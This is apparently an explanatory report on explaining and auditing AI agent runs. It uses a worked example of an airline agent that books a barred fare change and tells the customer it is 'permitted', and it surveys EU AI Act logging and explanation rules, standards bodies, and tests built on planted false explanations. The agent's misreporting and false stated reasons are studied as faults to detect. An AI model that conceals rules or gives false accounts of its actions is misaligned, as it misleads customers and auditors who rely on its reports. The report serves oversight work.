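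| A strong push on the activations stops the booking | Changing the fare class doesn't affect the booking | The push may exceed anything in normal use | Repeat at ordinary strengths |
| The lens shows "forbidden" | The agent tells the customer "permitted" | Concealment, or an echo of the policy text | Compare with a flexible ticket |
| The model never represents "barred" | The scaffold had cut the rule | Both are true, and the cut explains the failure | Restore the rule and rerun |

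A sensible rule would give each kind of evidence priority on the questions it can answer. The log should settle what happened, provided the agent couldn't alter it. Interventions should outweigh readings as evidence of what caused an action. Changes to the agent's ordinary inputs should outweigh forced changes to its activations as evidence of how it normally behaves. If the findings still conflict, the explanation should include both and mark the conflict as unresolved.

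### What a joint packet would need

Neither version of the Minimal Explanation Packet has a field that connects a reading inside the model to a claim about the run. A packet that held both might add these:

| Field | Example from the flight run |
|---|---|
| Place of the reading | Step 2, last token before the booking call, layer 20 |
| Model and method | Exact model version; the probe or lens used and the data behind it |
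| Claim it supports | "The model had registered that the ticket was barred" |
| Alternatives compared | Declining; booking the 15:00 flight |
| Translation | Which activations stand for "barred", and how to read them |
| Interventions | Pairs tested, share that matched, and share among pairs where the decision should change |
| Rival accounts | "The airline will refuse this customer" fits the same tests |
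| Causes outside the model | The booking tool has no fare check |
| Source | The provider took the reading; the airline can't repeat it |
| Conflicts | The agent told the customer the change was permitted |

The translation is the most important addition, because without it a reader can't tell why a pattern of activations should count as knowing a rule. An airline that rents its model would have to mark most of the internal fields "not measured". The rest of the packet therefore has to make sense without them, and an empty field should never be treated as evidence that the model hadn't registered the rule.

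## Should a standard be fixed now, and who would set it?

None of the main laws and standards for AI would make the airline fill in such a packet. European law comes closest. It requires logs from some systems and explanations of some decisions, but it includes no test of whether an explanation is true. For now, it is probably best to standardise the record of a run and the labels for checks on it, and to leave the form of the explanation open.

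### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as scoring credit applications and filtering job applicants. Changing flights isn't on the list, so the articles below wouldn't cover the airline's agent. They would cover a bank's agent that looks up an applicant's records, calls a scoring tool and recommends refusing a loan.

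*Article 12* requires such systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system). The article prescribes no format, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) points out, and for most systems it prescribes no fields. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Lawmakers have not written a similar list for agents.

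Two related articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 12 doesn't require the logs to be tamper-proof. Help Net Security's contributor argues that a log someone could edit without detection has no value as evidence, but the contributor is also building a product that signs logs.

*Article 13* requires that the bank, as deployer, receive enough information to interpret the system's output and use it properly, including instructions for collecting and reading the logs. This information describes the system in general and doesn't explain any particular run.

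*Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except critical infrastructure systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

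The bank might tell the applicant that its agent recommended refusal because of low income, and that an employee agreed. If the applicant's postcode had actually been the deciding factor in the agent's recommendation, the explanation would be false. A court might well decide that a false explanation isn't meaningful, but the article doesn't specify how anyone would find out that it was false.

BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, wants official guidelines to make deployers offer an explanation without being asked, and to let people file a complaint if they don't get one. Both measures would make explanations more common, though not necessarily more accurate.

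The July amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) come closest to a faithfulness rule. The EU's AI Office can now order companies it supervises to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". Anyone who gives the Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined. This power covers only some systems, mainly those built by the same company or group as their underlying general-purpose model.

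The same regulation postponed Articles 12 and 13 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety law. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Article 86 is in a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so it isn't clear whether the loan applicant could use the Article 86 right before December 2027.

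### What the standards bodies are working on

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems. The draft from ISO/IEC (2025) requires providers to choose which events to log based on risk. Logging software must make it possible to connect related events, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. VDE notes that the draft imposes no fixed schema, and its sample data structure is optional.

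In the flight run, the draft's triggers would probably capture the customer's request and the outcome. Much of the information the draft requires concerns software errors, and the flight run had none. The log would include "basic economy" only if the provider had identified forbidden fare changes as a risk. Two providers could therefore both comply with the draft, even if only one had a log that explained the failure.

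*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment. Under a 1991 agreement, the international bodies write the technical standard and the European bodies add a table that maps it to the law. A company that follows a standard officially listed under the Act is presumed to meet the legal requirement. An early catalogue entry lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European version of ISO/IEC 24970, less than six months before Article 12 applies.

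Lagonsin (2026), in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*, reported in July that the British standards body BSI had already published EN 18286, a standard written for the Act. It covers how a company manages quality, so it concerns procedures more than the record of any one run.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, comes closer to covering explanations. According to Raza and colleagues, it treats transparency as measurable and testable. It grades systems from 0 to 5, separately for groups such as users and accident investigators. For users, level 3 requires a function that explains the system's latest action on request, and level 4 requires one that explains what the system would do in a given situation. The grades depend on what kind of explanation is available, so a flight agent that always answered "it was the cheapest" might reach level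 3 even if price had no effect on its choices.

NIST, the US standards institute, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives the initiative's aims as confident adoption, security and interoperability. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three areas of work, which are industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. Explanations aren't among them, although reliable agent identities would help an auditor establish which agent did what. Pillsbury (2026) lists requests for comments and listening sessions as early steps, with deadlines in March and April.

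| Rule or standard | Concerns | Leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Records | Format, and fields for most systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information about the system | Explanations of single runs | Same dates as Article 12 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanations of decisions | Any test of faithfulness | Formally applies; practical effect before December 2027 unclear |
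| ISO/IEC 24970 | Records | A fixed schema; explanations | Final draft in June 2026 |
| IEEE 7001 | Availability of explanations | A causal test of them | Published; voluntary |
| NIST's agent initiative | Protocols, security, identity | Explanations | Early consultation in spring 2026 |

### The case for acting now

The strongest reason to set a standard soon is that nobody can record a run after it has ended. Keeping logs for six months doesn't help the loan applicant if the agent's prompt was never logged.

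Incompatible records also hold back research. Agent logs differ in structure and detail, so Vineis and colleagues had to convert each one to a common sequence before they could explain it. Results, such as the published gains in failure attribution, are also hard to compare between studies. A shared record would make it much easier to run every method on the same material, though it wouldn't make results comparable by itself.

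Auditors have the same problem on a larger scale. An auditor who checks ten banks shouldn't have to learn ten sets of field names or guess whether an empty field means "nothing happened" or "not recorded".

Delay also causes problems for lawmakers. The European Parliament and Council gave late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, by 16 months for Annex III systems. If the logging standards are late again, companies will have to guess what Article 12 requires or ask for another postponement.

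### The case for waiting

There is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. Three possible measures, trace support, altered reasons and a reader's predictions, gave different results for the explanation "it was the cheapest". A standard that picked one of them now might commit everyone to the wrong measure.

A standard could also make false explanations more convincing. Suppose 10 of every 100 packets contain a false explanation. A format check passes all 100, so 10% of the approved packets still contain one. Adding a weak check that catches two of the ten lowers this to 8 in 98, or about 8%. The approved packets are hardly more reliable, but they now have an official mark that a customer may take as proof that the explanation is true.

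Agents also change faster than standards do. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the ISO/IEC 24970 project started in October 2024. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol the following month. The 2025 draft of the standard acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

European lawmakers have already dropped one mandatory template, which the Act had empowered the Commission to set for plans to monitor systems after sale. The July amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027, partly to give providers more flexibility.

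These are good reasons not to fix a definition of faithfulness or a form for the explanation, but much weaker reasons not to record the prompt, the tool results and the model version. These records will be useful under almost any definition researchers eventually agree on, and later versions of a standard can add fields.

### Seeing a trace is not understanding it

Ehsan and colleagues (2026), as reported by Vineis and colleagues, raise a different objection. They argue that users need explanations that help them understand an agent, and that exposing its reasoning doesn't achieve that. They add that an agent stands between the user and outside resources such as websites and databases, so an explanation has to cover the user, the agent and those resources.

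The flight run supports this. Raza and colleagues list three things users want to know: why they got this result, how the agent arrived at it, and what it means for them. A full trace shows the second and perhaps part of the first. The customer with a forbidden booking mainly needs the third, specifically whether the airline will let them board, and the trace doesn't show that.

An older experiment shows that seeing a model's workings can even do harm. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some could see how the model weighted each feature, and others saw only its prediction. People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But people who could see the workings were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently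 because they had too much information to take in.

That was a small formula, not an agent, so the result may not carry over. There is little evidence for agents. Raza and colleagues have suggested a user study but not run one, and the annotators in Vineis and colleagues' experiment rated narratives without having to act on them. A useful study of a run like the flight change would also give some people a short answer to their own question, and ask everyone whether the booking is valid and what they would do next. It should include misleading explanations, since a format that helps people only when the explanation is true could be dangerous.

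The objection counts against any standard that treats publishing the trace as explaining the run. The trace is still worth keeping, because whoever writes the short answer for the customer needs it.

### Records and labels first

The middle course would standardise the minimum record described earlier, with an explicit mark for anything withheld or cut. It would also standardise labels showing which check each claim in an explanation has undergone and the result. The explanation itself could be a narrative, a table or a conversation.

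A label needs more than "verified". For the claim that the flight agent chose the 18:00 flight because it was cheapest, it might read:

- Check: changed the price from $290 to $330 and reran the booking step
- Runs: 20 at each price
- Result: bookings fell by 0.1, with a margin of error of 0.22
- Tester: the airline

Readers can see from this that the test was too small to be conclusive. Another team can repeat it or use a better method without first agreeing on a single definition of faithfulness.

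This course has two weaknesses. First, the labels are technical, and a company could advertise "checked against the log" to customers who will read it as "true". A standard should therefore require plain wording for the public, such as "the log supports these facts; nobody has tested the reasons". Second, companies might provide only the record and never produce a decent explanation. They should still have a duty to answer even if the standard leaves the form open, so rights like the one in Article 86 are needed alongside it.

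No single body is well placed to do all of this. Open-source projects such as OpenTelemetry already define field names and can revise them quickly. ISO/IEC could require particular fields for particular kinds of agent, though its draft avoids doing so. The European committees could then connect those requirements to the Act. It is not yet clear who should be responsible for the labels for checks. NIST would be a sensible choice because its main work is measurement, but it would have to widen its agent initiative.

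### Privacy, secrets and storage

A complete record of the flight run contains a person's name, travel plans and messages. The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to identify their privacy requirements and allows them to remove identifying details. Removing the passenger's name does not weaken the explanation, but removing the customer's messages could make it impossible to rerun the agent, since the rerun needs the text the model received. One solution is to replace names with consistent stand-ins before storage, keep the original text under stricter access for a limited time, and log every deletion.

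Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the airline may not want to publish its prompt and a model provider may withhold the full reasoning. But an auditor can inspect material that the public can't. According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft allows outside access only for authorized recipients who can keep the logs secure and delete them when they no longer need them. A standard could also require the record to list each withheld item as withheld, with its hash, so that the company can't swap in a different version later.

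Storage is less of an obstacle than it seems. If the airline handles 10,000 runs a day and keeps each for six months, it stores about 1.83 million runs at any time. Assume each token takes four bytes and storage costs 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month.

| Kind of run | Stored per run | Total | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 10,000 tokens | 40 KB | 73 GB | $2 |
| 500 steps, each item saved once | 2 MB | 3.7 TB | $84 |
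| 500 steps, full prompt saved at every step | 500 MB | 915 TB | $21,000 |

These figures leave out images, backups and the staff who manage access, which would probably cost more than the disks. Still, an airline that saves each item once can't reasonably claim that storing the text is too expensive.

Users and auditors also need different views of the same run. The customer should get a sentence or two about the ticket, while the auditor gets the policy text, the tool results and the labels. Yan and colleagues showed for an older kind of agent that one log can produce several levels of explanation. The shorter view may leave things out, but each of its claims should link to an item in the longer one. The airline then can't tell the customer that a change is permitted when the auditor's copy contains the rule that forbids it.

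### A test with false explanations

Validators such as Harbor's check whether a file has the right structure, which a false explanation can easily have. A better conformance test would give the checking software some explanations that the testers know to be false. For the flight run, these might include:

| False or misleading explanation | Fault | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| "The ticket was flexible." | Contradicts the record | Comparing it with the lookup result |
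| "The 18:00 flight was within budget and the booking succeeded." | Omits the ban on changes | A list of events that the explanation must cover |
| "The search results show that the change is allowed." | Cites a real record that doesn't support the claim | Reading the cited record |
| "It chose the cheaper flight to save money", about an agent built to pick the last flight listed | Gives a false reason | Changing the prices and the order, then rerunning |

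The last row requires testers to know the agent's real reason, so they would have to plant it, much as Zaman and Srivastava planted false beliefs. A checker that only reads traces should be allowed to return "can't tell" for this row, but it should fail if it certifies the reason as true.

The test also needs to include true explanations, because software that rejected every explanation would catch all the false ones. In Vineis and colleagues' study, for example, the LLM judge caught most of the unfaithful narratives but also rejected many acceptable ones.

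The test also needs enough cases. A checker that misses 5% of false explanations of one kind has about a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). If a checker catches all 59, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of that kind. Covering the four kinds in the table would take 236 false explanations and a similar number of true ones, which is a modest amount of work for a certificate that many companies would rely on.

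People independent of the checker's developers should write the test cases, keep some secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise developers could tune their software to the test. A certificate should also name the versions of the checker and of any model inside it, and lapse when either changes.
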